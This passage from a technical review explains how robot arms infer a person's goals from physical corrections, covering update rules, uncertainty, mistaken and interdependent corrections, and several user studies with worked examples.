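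The data come from recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it fitted shapes into coloured holes. Each person watched 64 attempts in a one-hour session and could step in at any time. The robot's targets were sometimes slightly off or in the wrong hole. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that successful attempts would earn them a bonus, but the robot followed a script and everyone received the full bonus. The recordings contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections, and the analysis used only the first correction in each attempt.

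The researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from seven features of the robot's motion, how likely a person was to have intervened by each moment. The features included how directly the robot was heading for the target and how efficient its path was. Given an intervention at time t_c during the robot's trajectory ξ, they then ran the model backwards to score each candidate target g:

P(g | t_c, ξ) ∝ P(t_c | g, ξ)

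One model inferred the person's target from when they stepped in to correct the robot. A target became more probable if people who wanted it would have been likely to step in at that moment. A second model used only where the person grasped the gripper and which way they first moved it, and a third combined both kinds of evidence.

Over 50 random divisions of the data, the combined model located the target better than either of the others, but only when the test excluded corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path. With those included, it did worse than the model without timing. Many participants had waited until near the end, when the gripper was already close enough to the right hole for its position to indicate the target. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very near the target. Timing therefore seems useful for guessing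 early where a push is heading, at least in a task with a single destination. Wang and colleagues suggest that it might help more in tasks where the final position doesn't reveal the goal, but they have not tested this.

The study's seven-feature network also predicted interventions better than a version that used only a Boltzmann measure of how efficient the robot's path was. This is evidence that path length alone doesn't explain interventions, though a Boltzmann model with a richer reward might have done better. Surprisingly, predictions improved when the researchers removed distance to the target from the features, which suggests that people responded more to how the robot moved than to how far it still had to go.

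In a later study, Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from the same 120 people to learn a score for each moment of the robot's motion. They turned every correction into pairs in which one moment should score higher than another. For the motion after the intervention, they lined up the person's path with the path the robot had planned and assumed that the person's was better at each of 30 matching points. For the motion before it, they assumed that things had been getting steadily worse, so each moment should score higher than the next. If V is the score, the probability that moment a is better than moment b is

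P(a better than b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) / σ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and σ allows for noise in people's judgements.

They tested the scores on two tasks. The first was to infer the target, with zero error being perfect. In the trials they ran to choose their final design, the pairs from after the intervention had an average error of 0.07, the pairs from before it had 0.16, and comparing the two whole paths as a single pair gave 0.70. The second task was to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The pairs from before the intervention did best, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 for the pairs from after it. A model that used both kinds of pair came first at inferring the target and second at forecasting, but it did not differ significantly from the better single kind on either task. It also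 worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

A weighted sum of the features did far worse than a neural network at inferring the target. With the pairs from after the intervention, for example, its error was 1.57, compared with 0.07 for the network. The features described motion, such as its smoothness and direction, so the result doesn't show that a weighted sum would fail with features like height and closeness to a laptop.

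These results don't show that a robot can work out an unknown goal by itself, because the researchers supplied the true target during training and again when forecasting. Every trial in the data ended in a correction, so the forecasts cover only when a person will step in, not whether they will. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections needed.

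### What silence means

In at least 3,850 of the 7,435 episodes, nobody corrected the robot. A robot that could also learn from these episodes would have far more evidence than one that learns only from corrections, but it would need to infer why the person did nothing.

The person may have approved. Jeon and colleagues show how to express this in the case of an off switch, where the person either presses the switch or lets the robot carry on. Write ξ_off for the path on which the robot freezes where it is. Then

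P(no intervention | θ) = exp[βR(ξ_r; θ)] / (exp[βR(ξ_r; θ)] + exp[βR(ξ_off; θ)])

Under this model, a person's silence is evidence that the robot should carry on rather than freeze. This is weak approval, since almost anything may be better than leaving a cup of coffee in mid-air. If the person could also have pushed the arm, silence is evidence about the paths those pushes would have produced too. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to the type of feedback a person chooses. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen not to nudge the arm, which suggests that a nudge would not have been enough.

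The person may instead have wanted something better but not enough to get up. Somebody who weighs effort against improvement will do nothing if, for every available push,

R(ξ_h; θ*) − R(ξ_r; θ*) < λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²

At the desk, moving the cup from path A to B gains 0.15 and moving it to C gains 0.65. With effort penalties of 0.1 and 0.9, the person would push to B. If the penalty for B rose to 0.2, neither push would be worth the effort, and the person would silently accept path A, the worst of the three. Wang and Fitzgerald's comparison method, adapted from an earlier system called MILE, includes a similar threshold. The person is likely to intervene only if the robot falls short of what they want by more than a certain amount, which the method estimates from data. The estimate needs many interventions because a single silence could come from either a satisfied person or a tolerant one.

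A person may also fail to correct a robot because they weren't looking. Suppose an attentive person leaves a good path uncorrected 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Silence is then 4.5 times as likely after a good path as after a bad one. If the person looks up only half the time, the chance of silence rises to 95% for the good path and 60% for the bad one, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. A robot that doesn't know how often people look away will overestimate their approval, and the error will grow with every uncorrected run.

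The late corrections in the block experiment suggest that treating silence as approval is a problem in practice. Participants had agreed to supervise and thought their pay depended on the robot's success, yet many let it travel most of the way before objecting. They may have been hoping it would recover, or waiting to be sure which hole it was heading for. A robot that learned from their silence would have counted it as evidence for a motion they were about to reject. People at home, with other things to do, would probably be even slower to object. A robot could also read too much into a correction, since people sometimes step in needlessly.

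When no one pushes on the arm, Losey and colleagues' method takes the intended trajectory to be the robot's own and leaves the weights unchanged. This caution means the robot learns nothing from a person who approves of its motion and so doesn't intervene, but it also doesn't mistake a person's absence for approval.

### Means mistaken for ends

A robot may correctly infer that a person prefers one motion to another and still misunderstand why. Suppose somebody guides a cup to a point just above a coaster so that the robot can set it down safely from there. If the robot attaches reward to the hovering rather than to getting the cup onto the coaster, it might have little reason to set the cup down.

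Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a small confusion of this kind can have the worst possible result. Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the final state, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state.

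With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns only about 1.03 because the agent spends so long in the common state between visits. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step under the intended reward, the lowest any policy can get.

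The theorem covers learned rewards that mix a state's reward with its value, meaning the future reward that the state leads to under the best policy, measured against the long-run average. Up to scaling and the addition of a constant, the learned reward is

r̂ = (1 − b)r + bV*

where r is the intended reward, V* is the value and b is the degree of confusion. For any minimum degree above zero, however small, the best policy under r̂ earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem assumes that the agent optimises its long-run average reward perfectly and applies only to this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit the states with high reward but can keep returning to unrewarding states that lead to them. They also concede that their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real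 settings.

A second result explains how a learner could end up with such a reward. Suppose people judge a stretch of motion by the reward along it plus the value of the state where it ends:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V*(s_T)

Suppose the learner assumes that people count only the reward along the way. Given unlimited comparisons between single steps, it learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. This requires that the two steps in each comparison start from the same state and that the comparisons together link all the states.

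This model of choice is somewhat reassuring about corrections that the robot has spread along a whole path. Zhang and Dragan's rules keep the end of the path fixed, so the corrected and original paths finish in the same state and their V* terms cancel. If the paths also take the same time, the comparison depends only on reward. A planner with a fixed endpoint and duration also can't hover above the coaster forever.

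The objection applies much more strongly to learning from separate moments, as Wang and Fitzgerald do. People often step in because they can see a failure coming, so a low score just before an intervention may reflect what was about to happen rather than anything wrong at that instant. They aptly call their score a value function, but they also describe it as approximating the person's reward. A robot that maximised it as a reward might linger in promising positions. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward was supposed to fetch a key but stayed at the top of a ladder on the way.

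Even when the robot compares whole paths, the features it uses can be means to a goal rather than the goal itself. The person at the desk keeps the cup away from the laptop to avoid spilling coffee on it. A robot that learns only to value distance from the laptop will take the same long detour with an empty cup. If the person then pushes the empty cup back towards the shorter route, the new correction will seem to contradict the earlier one, unless the robot has a feature for whether the cup is full.

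## Adding corrections into one running estimate

One push gives little evidence about the goal, and people usually correct a robot more than once. The robot needs to combine each new correction with the earlier ones, quickly enough to change course while the person is still beside it. Bajcsy and colleagues derived a common method for this in 2017, and Losey and colleagues later explained it in more detail. The robot keeps one estimate of the weights and, after each correction, uses a one-line formula to shift that estimate in proportion to the difference in features between the corrected path and the planned one.

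### A decision problem with a hidden goal

The derivation starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can measure x, its joint positions and speeds, but not θ, the weights in the person's head. At each moment the robot applies torques u_r to its joints, and the person may add torques u_h by pushing. The reward at that moment is

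r(x, u_r, u_h; θ) = θ · φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

The robot should do the task the way the person wants, with as little pushing from them as possible. Each push moves the arm and gives evidence about the weights θ. The robot keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for every possible set of weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each push.

A full solution would give the best torque for every combination of arm position and belief. It would account for how well each action serves the goals that currently seem likely and for what the robot might learn from the person's reaction. For example, a robot unsure about the laptop might approach it slowly to give the person time to object.

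A real robot arm could not compute such a solution fast enough to respond to a push. For an arm with seven joints and three features, the state contains 17 continuous numbers. Losey and colleagues point to a solver from 2017 that could not exactly solve a toy problem with four such numbers within a second. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore use the POMDP to define the right response, then simplify the problem so that a robot can compute a close approximation.

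### The simplifications and their costs

They begin by assuming that the robot will know θ exactly at the next timestep. This approximation, called QMDP, separates estimating the goal from planning. The value of an action becomes an average over the possible goals:

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ

A robot that expects its uncertainty to disappear in a moment has no reason to gather information, so it will never approach the laptop slowly to see whether anyone objects. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, accept this limitation for robots that people steer with a joystick, because the users provide input all the time and the robot gets information without seeking it. This argument is weaker for corrections, because a person who pushes the robot only when something goes wrong may give no input for most of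 the task. One advantage of the approximation here is that the robot plans as if it were alone, so it never relies on the person to move its arm.

The robot also replaces its belief with a single set of weights, the most probable one given the corrections so far. This is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, written θ̂ here. The replacement discards all information about how sure the robot was.

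Even with one set of weights, working out the best action for every state takes too long. The robot instead plans a single path that is best under θ̂ and tracks it with an impedance controller, which lets the person push the arm aside. Losey and colleagues say that preferences about the timing of a motion would need a different approach. Their robot replans the path from its original start, even halfway through the task, because if the plan always began wherever the arm was, the arm would never resist a push and the person could not feel where it was meant to go.

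A push also has to become a whole path before the robot can compare it with the plan. The robot bends its planned path ξ_r in the direction of the force:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h contains the person's force at the present moment and zeros at all other times. A⁻¹ is the same spreading matrix as in Zhang and Dragan's rules, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. This lets the robot score a path by adding up features instead of solving a new planning problem for every θ it considers. But any error in the spreading rule enters the estimate as if the person had intended it.

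Next, Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the corrections are independent given the goal, so the robot can multiply their probabilities. But the robot updates its estimate at every timestep during a push, so one long push counts as many separate pieces of evidence, even if it reflects a single judgement. Li and Canberk drop the independence assumption.

The remaining obstacle is the Boltzmann model's sum over all possible paths. Laplace's method approximates it from the height and curvature of the function at one point, here the robot's own path. It gives

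P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp[R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²]

This approximation works best when ξ_r is close to the best path under θ and the curvature is similar for every θ. But ξ_r is the best path only under the robot's current estimate, so the approximation may be poor for weights far from that estimate. Those weights matter most when the robot's initial estimate is badly wrong.

In the desk example, the approximation happens to help. It leaves only the comparison between B and A, so the push to B no longer counts slightly against the person's true weights, as it did in the full sum.

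### The update rule

The robot also needs a starting guess, θ̂⁰, which can be the reward an engineer wrote. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the intended weights lie around this guess in a bell-shaped distribution with variance α:

P(θ) ∝ exp[−‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α]

Multiplying this by the probabilities of all the corrections and taking logarithms gives the quantity that the robot has to maximise:

θ · Σ[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

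The sum runs over every correction so far. The effort penalty has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. The first part grows as the weights give the corrected paths more reward relative to the planned ones. By itself it has no maximum, since doubling the weights doubles the gap in reward. The second part keeps the answer finite by penalising distance from the starting guess.

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to θ is zero:

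Σ[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − (θ − θ̂⁰) / α = 0

Rearranging gives the estimate after corrections 0 to t:

θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂⁰ + α Σ[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

The previous estimate, θ̂ᵗ, already contains every term of the sum except the latest, so the robot only has to add that one:

θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂ᵗ + α[Φ(ξ_hᵗ) − Φ(ξ_rᵗ)]

The new weights equal the old weights plus a step size times the feature difference between the corrected and planned paths. A correction that raises or lowers a feature therefore moves that feature's weight in the same direction. The robot then replans with the new weights, and the cycle repeats as long as the person keeps pushing.

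The estimate always equals the starting guess plus the step size times the sum of all past feature differences. Neither the starting guess nor any past difference fades with time, so if an engineer began with a badly wrong weight, the corrections have to offset that error. The order of the differences does not change their sum, but it can still matter in practice because an early correction changes the path the robot plans next, and therefore what the person has left to correct.

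The additive rule also changes the weights by the same amount whenever it gets the same feature difference, even if the robot already expected the push. Under the full Boltzmann model, a push would change the estimate less the more the robot expected it. With the additive rule, updates get smaller only through replanning. As the robot's path improves, the person has less to correct, and the feature differences shrink.

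Researchers had already arrived at the same update in other ways. It matches the update in coactive learning, for which Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a bound on average regret, if the corrected path is the robot's path with one point moved. It also matches maximum margin planning without the loss function, if the corrected path counts as a new demonstration. Bajcsy and colleagues added the derivation from a hidden goal. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) defines the step more generally as the direction in weight space that most increases the reward of the corrected state relative to the uncorrected one. This form also applies to rewards that are not weighted sums.

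### Two pushes at the desk

The robot at the desk starts with the engineer's weights, (0, 0, −1), for height, closeness to the laptop and length. The step size is 0.5. The length weight stays at −1 throughout, as in Losey and colleagues' simulations, and this sets the scale for the other two weights.

The robot plans path A, and the person presses the cup down to path B. Height falls from 0.8 to 0.3, a difference of −0.5, while closeness to the laptop stays at 0.9. The height weight becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and with this weight the robot picks B.

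The person then moves the cup from path B to path C. Height doesn't change, but closeness falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The laptop weight becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4, and the robot picks C.

| Weights (height, laptop, length) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0, 0, −1) | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | A |
| After the push to B: (−0.25, 0, −1) | −0.4 | −0.375 | −0.675 | B |
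| After the push to C: (−0.25, −0.4, −1) | −0.76 | −0.735 | −0.715 | C |
| Intended: (−0.5, −1, −1) | −1.5 | −1.35 | −0.85 | C |

A single push from A straight to C would have given the same weights, since the feature differences from A to B and from B to C add up to the difference from A to C.

The robot now takes the path the person wants, but its weights for height and the laptop are (−0.25, −0.4) rather than (−0.5, −1). It scores C only 0.02 above B, whereas the person prefers C by 0.5. Nobody would notice the difference on this desk, so there is nothing left to correct and the weights stop changing.

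The error can also affect which path the robot chooses at another desk. Suppose the robot can either pass close to a laptop, with closeness 0.9 and length 0.2, or take a detour at the same height, with closeness 0.1 and length 0.7. The detour reduces closeness by 0.8 and adds 0.5 to the length. Under the robot's weights, the reduction in closeness is worth 0.32, so the detour isn't worthwhile. Under the person's weights, the reduction is worth 0.8, so the detour is worthwhile. The robot passes close to the laptop, and the person has to push it again.

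The result also depends on the step size. With a step of 0.1, the first push would change the height weight only to −0.05, and the robot would go back to path A. Path B becomes better only when the height weight falls below −0.2, so the person would have to make the same correction five times. With a step of 3, one push would take the height weight to −1.5, three times its intended value, and on other desks the robot would go too far out of its way to keep the cup low.

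Mehta and colleagues give the condition for one correction to bring the estimate closer to the intended weights. If e is the gap θ* − θ̂ and g is the feature difference, the condition is

α‖g‖² < 2(e · g)

For the push from A to B, e is (−0.5, −1) and g is (−0.5, 0), leaving out the fixed length weight, so any step size below 2 reduces the error. The robot can't check this because e depends on the weights it is trying to find.

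### What a single estimate leaves out

After the first push, the robot's weight on the laptop is zero because nobody has given it any evidence about the laptop. Zero would also be the right weight if a person had told the robot that the laptop doesn't matter, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

A full probability distribution over goals would record the robot's uncertainty about the laptop weight. The most likely weight would still be near zero, but the spread would be wide. With a step size of 0.5, the starting distribution has a variance of 0.5, so a weight about 0.7 either side of zero would be unsurprising. A cautious robot could plan for the bad end of that range. With a laptop weight of −0.7, path B scores −1.005 and path C scores −0.745, so the robot would take C without needing the second push. If the person turned out not to care about the laptop, the detour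 would have been unnecessary.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give an example in which the missing information matters more. A person pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop, and the push happens to move it away from a nearby table too. The additive rule lowers the weights for both the laptop and the table. The robot will then avoid carrying coffee over the table, even if the person would have liked that route.

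Their remedy is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. It keeps a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. The update looks almost the same as before:

θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂ᵗ + Kᵗ[Φ(ξ_hᵗ) − Φ(ξ_rᵗ)]

The gain matrix K replaces the step size α. The robot calculates K from P, from the noise it expects in people's corrections, and from how much the features of its best path would change if the weights changed. The less sure the robot is about a weight, the more a correction changes it.

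In the simplest case, there is one weight, the starting uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1, the features change one for one with the weight, and the person's preferences don't drift. The gain is then 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. With a fixed step size, by contrast, a bad push after a hundred good corrections can move the estimate as far as it could have at the start.

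Losey and O'Malley tested the filter in simulation on 48 arrangements of a robot, a laptop and a table. The simulated person corrected one point on the path at a time, wherever the robot was furthest off. The filter assumes that people aim for the best path and miss at random, so these corrections violated its assumptions. It still had lower error and regret than the additive rule, whose step size was set to match the filter's average gain. A third robot used its uncertainty to choose the arrangements in which it was corrected. This helped most when the robot already had low uncertainty about one weight but high uncertainty about the other. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how much the filter would help with real people.

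Considering a wider range of possible goals can help users, as Javdani and colleagues found when people steered a robot's fork towards bites of food. The comparison system gave no help until it could predict with confidence which bite the user wanted. This took 29.4 seconds on average, and the system helped only 31% of the time. Their own system weighted every bite by its probability, so it could turn the fork and approach the plate before it had identified the right bite. Users finished faster and with less joystick input. A robot using the additive rule has the opposite problem to the comparison system, because it acts on its best guess immediately, however poor the evidence.

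The running estimate also discards the individual corrections. If one person pushes the cup away from the laptop and later pushes it back by the same amount, while another never touches it, the robot ends up with the same weights for both, though the first person's corrections suggest that something about the situation had changed. A robot that stored its corrections could go back to them when a designer added a new feature. Wang's neural network learns from a stored set of corrections, but this takes more memory and computation than a sum, which needs only one number per feature and can change the plan in the middle of a push.

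### Learning compared with bending the path

Losey and colleagues measured some of the performance lost through their approximations in a simulation in which the robot was a point carrying a cup across a plane. The robot's initial objective counted only path length, while the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. They compared the additive rule with the QMDP solution, which keeps a full probability distribution over goals. They allowed only two possible goals so that QMDP could be computed, and gave the correct one a starting probability of 0.1.

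When the simulated person behaved as the observation model assumes, normalised regret was 0.55 for QMDP and 0.62 for the additive rule. When the person guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far, QMDP again had the lower regret, partly because the person had to correct it at one fewer timestep. Both methods did much better than impedance control without learning, and Losey and colleagues call the difference between the two negligible by comparison.

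Regret about 13% higher seems a small drawback for a method that runs in real time, but the test doesn't measure two of the larger ones. Neither the method nor QMDP gathers information, so comparing them can't show how much regret that adds. The test also had only one unknown weight and two possible goals, so the robot could not confuse one feature with another.

Another experiment tested whether the robot needs to learn a goal at all. It already bends its path to work out what the person intended, so it could just follow the bent path. Losey and O'Malley had developed this approach in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). With this approach, the robot keeps the correction for the rest of the task instead of returning to its original plan, but it doesn't change its weights.

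In the simulation, the person wanted the robot to avoid carrying coffee over a laptop. Two robots bent their paths in the same way after a push, but only one used the bent path to update its weights. That robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot's path changed only gradually, near each push, and it needed more corrections and more effort from the person. This is strong evidence that the benefit came from changing the goal, since the robots' responses were otherwise the same. The advantage depends on the robot having a feature for the laptop. If the person had been steering it around something that none of its features described, a bent path would at least have kept the shape of the push.

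### The study with ten people

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the rule on a real robot arm with seven joints. They recruited ten people at Berkeley, aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds. Each participant worked with a learning robot and with an impedance-controlled robot that yielded to pushes but never changed its goal. The researchers varied which robot came first because the order could affect the comparison.

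After a practice task, participants corrected the robot on the upright-cup, table and laptop tasks. They tried each task twice with each robot, for 15 seconds per attempt. The robot had only two features per task, path length and the one that needed correcting, so it learned a single weight.

The learning robot did better on all three physical measures. Each F statistic below is the ratio of the variation between the two robots to the variation left over in the data, so a value near 1 would suggest no difference.

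| Measure | Result with the learning robot | F(1, 116) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total force people applied | Lower | 86.29 | < 0.0001 |
| Time spent pushing | Lower | 75.52 | < 0.0001 |
| Task cost | Lower | 21.85 | < 0.0001 |

Participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales, where higher scores are better. The learning robot scored 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other robot. It scored 5.1 against 1.25 for requiring little effort, and 4.8 against 1.8 for collaboration.

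The learning robot was no more predictable than the impedance-controlled robot. Participants gave it 4.7 against 4.9 for how easy it was to anticipate its response to a correction, and 3.7 against 3.1 on whether its responses were surprising. Neither difference was statistically significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. The desk example suggests how this could happen. With a step size of 0.1, the first four pushes change the weights but not the path, and the fifth makes the robot switch from A to B, so a person who can see only the path would have no warning of the switch.

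People also seemed to get used to the impedance-controlled robot more easily. Their second attempts with it were marginally better than their first, while second attempts with the learning robot were not.

The researchers chose the goal themselves. They showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to produce the desired behaviour with as little pushing as possible. Choosing the goal let the researchers measure the cost, since nobody can observe what a person privately wants. But as in Zhang and Dragan's experiment, participants were passing on a goal they had just seen, whereas someone at home might change their mind after watching the robot. The cost measure also covered only the feature that needed correcting, so a robot that lowered the cup perfectly but took an odd route would not have been penalised for the route.

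The impedance-controlled robot was also an easy baseline to beat. It was designed to return to the wrong path whenever the person let go, so it could hardly score well on "The robot learned from my corrections", one of the survey items on understanding. The robot that bends its path and keeps it bent would have been a harder test, but participants didn't try it.

The reductions in force and time are still convincing evidence that the rule works on a physical arm with real people, whose pushes are less tidy than simulated ones. But in each task only one weight was wrong, and the robot knew which one. With several unknown weights, the rule adds every feature difference to the estimate, including those the person didn't intend. Ngui and colleagues point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop can also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture.

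## Mistaken corrections and corrections that belong together

It is hard to push a robot arm in exactly one direction. Suppose the person at the desk presses the cup down from path A and accidentally pulls it slightly towards the laptop. The height falls from 0.8 to 0.3, as it did in the clean push to path B, but closeness to the laptop rises from 0.9 to 1.0. With a step size of 0.5, the additive rule changes the height weight to −0.25 and the laptop weight to 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.05. The robot gets a small reward for carrying coffee near the laptop, although the person's own weight on closeness is −1. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

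The push improved the path. If the new path is as long as path B, it scores −1.45 under the person's weights, compared with −1.5 for path A. But on another desk, the robot would take a path up to 0.04 longer to pass the laptop at a closeness of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

Mistakes in random directions tend to cancel as the robot adds up corrections, but consistent mistakes accumulate. Someone who always pulls the arm a little towards their own body will keep adding to a weight they didn't mean to change, until the robot's path visibly changes and they have to push it back.

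### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues' remedy is to update only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the sloppy push, height changed by 0.5 and closeness to the laptop by 0.1, so the robot lowers the weight on height to −0.25 and leaves the weight on closeness at zero.

The remedy assumes that the person wants to change a single feature at any given moment, and the robot has to work out which. If the person were trying to change weight i and pushed perfectly, the features would change in the direction

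J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ_i

This is how the features of the robot's best path would respond to a small change in that weight. Write ΔΦ for the feature change that the robot actually observed. The robot then scores each feature by

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

and picks the most probable one. Calculating J_i takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The most probable feature is then simply the one with the largest change.

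Which feature change counts as largest depends on how the designer scales the features. Losey and colleagues scale theirs to be equally sensitive. If a designer instead divided heights by ten, the sloppy push would register as a height change of only 0.05. The robot would treat closeness as the intended feature, raise the weight on closeness to +0.05 and learn nothing about height.

The rule also fails when a person wants to change two features at once. Suppose they push the cup from path A straight to path C, which lowers height by 0.5 and closeness by 0.8. The robot updates only the laptop weight, to −0.4. With the weights (0, −0.4, −1), path A scores −0.56 and path C scores −0.64, so the robot goes back to A. Under the additive rule, it would have taken C. A real push lasts for many timesteps, and the robot can pick a different feature at each one, which gives it some chance of learning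 about both.

A slip can also be larger than the change the person intended, and then the robot learns only from the slip. This probably happens more often as the robot improves, because the adjustments people want get smaller while their hands stay just as imprecise.

Losey and colleagues first tested the rule in simulation. Only the weight on the table feature was wrong, but the person's pushes were noisy and tended to pull the robot towards their body. With the additive rule, the person corrected the robot on an average of 5.24 timesteps, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned about staying close to them. With the one-feature rule, the average was 3.56, about a third lower. When the person pushed perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour.

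They then asked 12 people to correct a real arm carrying a cup, using both rules. In one task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong. In the other, the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too. The table below compares the one-feature rule's results with the additive rule's.

| Measure | One weight wrong | Several weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and intended weights | No significant difference | Better |
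| Regret of the final learned path | No improvement | Lower |
| Final error in the cup's angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Final error in distance from the table | Larger | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

When only one weight was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the cup's angle, which the robot already had right, but made it harder to teach the distance from the table. In the simulation, by contrast, the rule helped even in this case. Real pushes may sometimes have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, causing the robot to discard the intended correction. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching task becomes more complex.

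Participants felt that the one-feature robot updated its goal more correctly and left them less to undo. They did not use significantly less force or time correcting it, and regret for the path the arm actually followed did not differ overall. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, which may have influenced both the pushes and the ratings.

Another approach is to help people give clearer corrections. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explains in ordinary language which features it is unsure about. In the user study, people who received these explanations gave more informative corrective demonstrations than people who had no guidance or had only watched the robot move.

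### Corrections that depend on each other

People sometimes make one thing worse on purpose because they plan to fix it with their next correction. Li and Canberk give the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from the wet area brings it closer to the other and squeezes the bag, so the person then moves the other arm to restore the gap.

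Suppose the bag's path has two features, wetness and squeezing. The robot's plan scores 1 for wetness and 0 for squeezing. Pushing one arm changes these to 0 and 0.5, and then pushing the other changes them to 0 and 0. With a step size of 0.5, the additive rule raises the squeezing weight to +0.25 after the first push. If the robot has not replanned before the second push, that push returns the weight to zero. The robot is then indifferent to squeezing, although the person devoted the second push to undoing it. If the robot does replan between pushes, it may squeeze the bag even harder.

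The information disappears because the robot treats the corrections as independent, as though the person had forgotten the previous pushes and had no plan for the next. Li and Canberk instead give the whole sequence of K corrections a single score:

D(ξ_h¹, …, ξ_hᴷ; θ) = Σ ρᴷ⁻ᵏ R(ξ_hᵏ; θ) − λ Σ ‖a_k‖²

Here ξ_hᵏ is the path after correction k, a_k is the push, and λ sets the weight given to effort. The discount ρ can make earlier paths count for less, which makes sense if the person had not finished fixing them. Intermediate paths still count, because someone who cares about the groceries won't let the robot crush them just to avoid an extra push.

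A high score is not enough to make a goal probable, because some goals are easy to score well on. The robot therefore compares the score with D*, the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have earned under the same goal:

P(ξ_h¹, …, ξ_hᴷ | θ) ≈ exp[D(ξ_h¹, …, ξ_hᴷ; θ) − D*(θ)]

In this example, a careful person puts a weight of −1 on both wetness and squeezing, and a careless person gives squeezing no weight. Each push subtracts 0.3 from the score for effort, and there is no discount. Under the careful goal, the two paths have rewards of −0.5 and 0, so the sequence scores −1.1, which equals D* if no better pair of pushes was possible. Under the careless goal, the sequence scores −0.6, but the person could have stopped after pushing one arm and scored −0.3. The sequence is therefore about 1.35 times as likely under the careful goal. If the robot instead compared the rewards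 before and after each push separately, one push would favour the careless goal as much as the other favoured the careful goal, and the odds would stay even.

The one-feature rule would also get this example right, because the robot would learn only about wetness from one push and only about squeezing from the other. Li and Canberk did not include that rule in their comparisons, so their results don't show how much of the problem it would solve.

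Finding D* is the slow part because the computer must search over both when and how to push. Li and Canberk's method samples random times and then optimises the pushes for those times. It does this before the task begins, for a limited set of candidate goals, so that during the task the robot only has to score the corrections it receives.

An experiment compared learning from the whole sequence of corrections with two alternatives. One treated corrections as independent, and the other compared only the final corrected path with the original. Fifteen people used arrow keys to steer simulated robots in a browser. The sequence method was the most accurate with both one robot and a team of two. The final-path method did about as well with one robot but much worse with two, because even skilled users could not produce a final path that showed everything they wanted.

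Nine people then corrected two real arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to identify the intended goal from three candidates.

| Method | Correct goal identified |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.22% |
| Final path only | 53.33% |
| Independent corrections | 31.11% |

The independent method did no better than chance, since guessing among the three candidate goals would be right a third of the time. The probability it assigned to the right goal sometimes started high and fell as people made more corrections. More corrections will not help a robot that misreads each one in the same way. The task suited the sequence method particularly well, though, because people could not fix one arm without disturbing the bag. Li and Canberk also chose the intended goal and showed it to participants, so the robot never faced a goal outside those candidates.

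### Making the estimate harder to disturb

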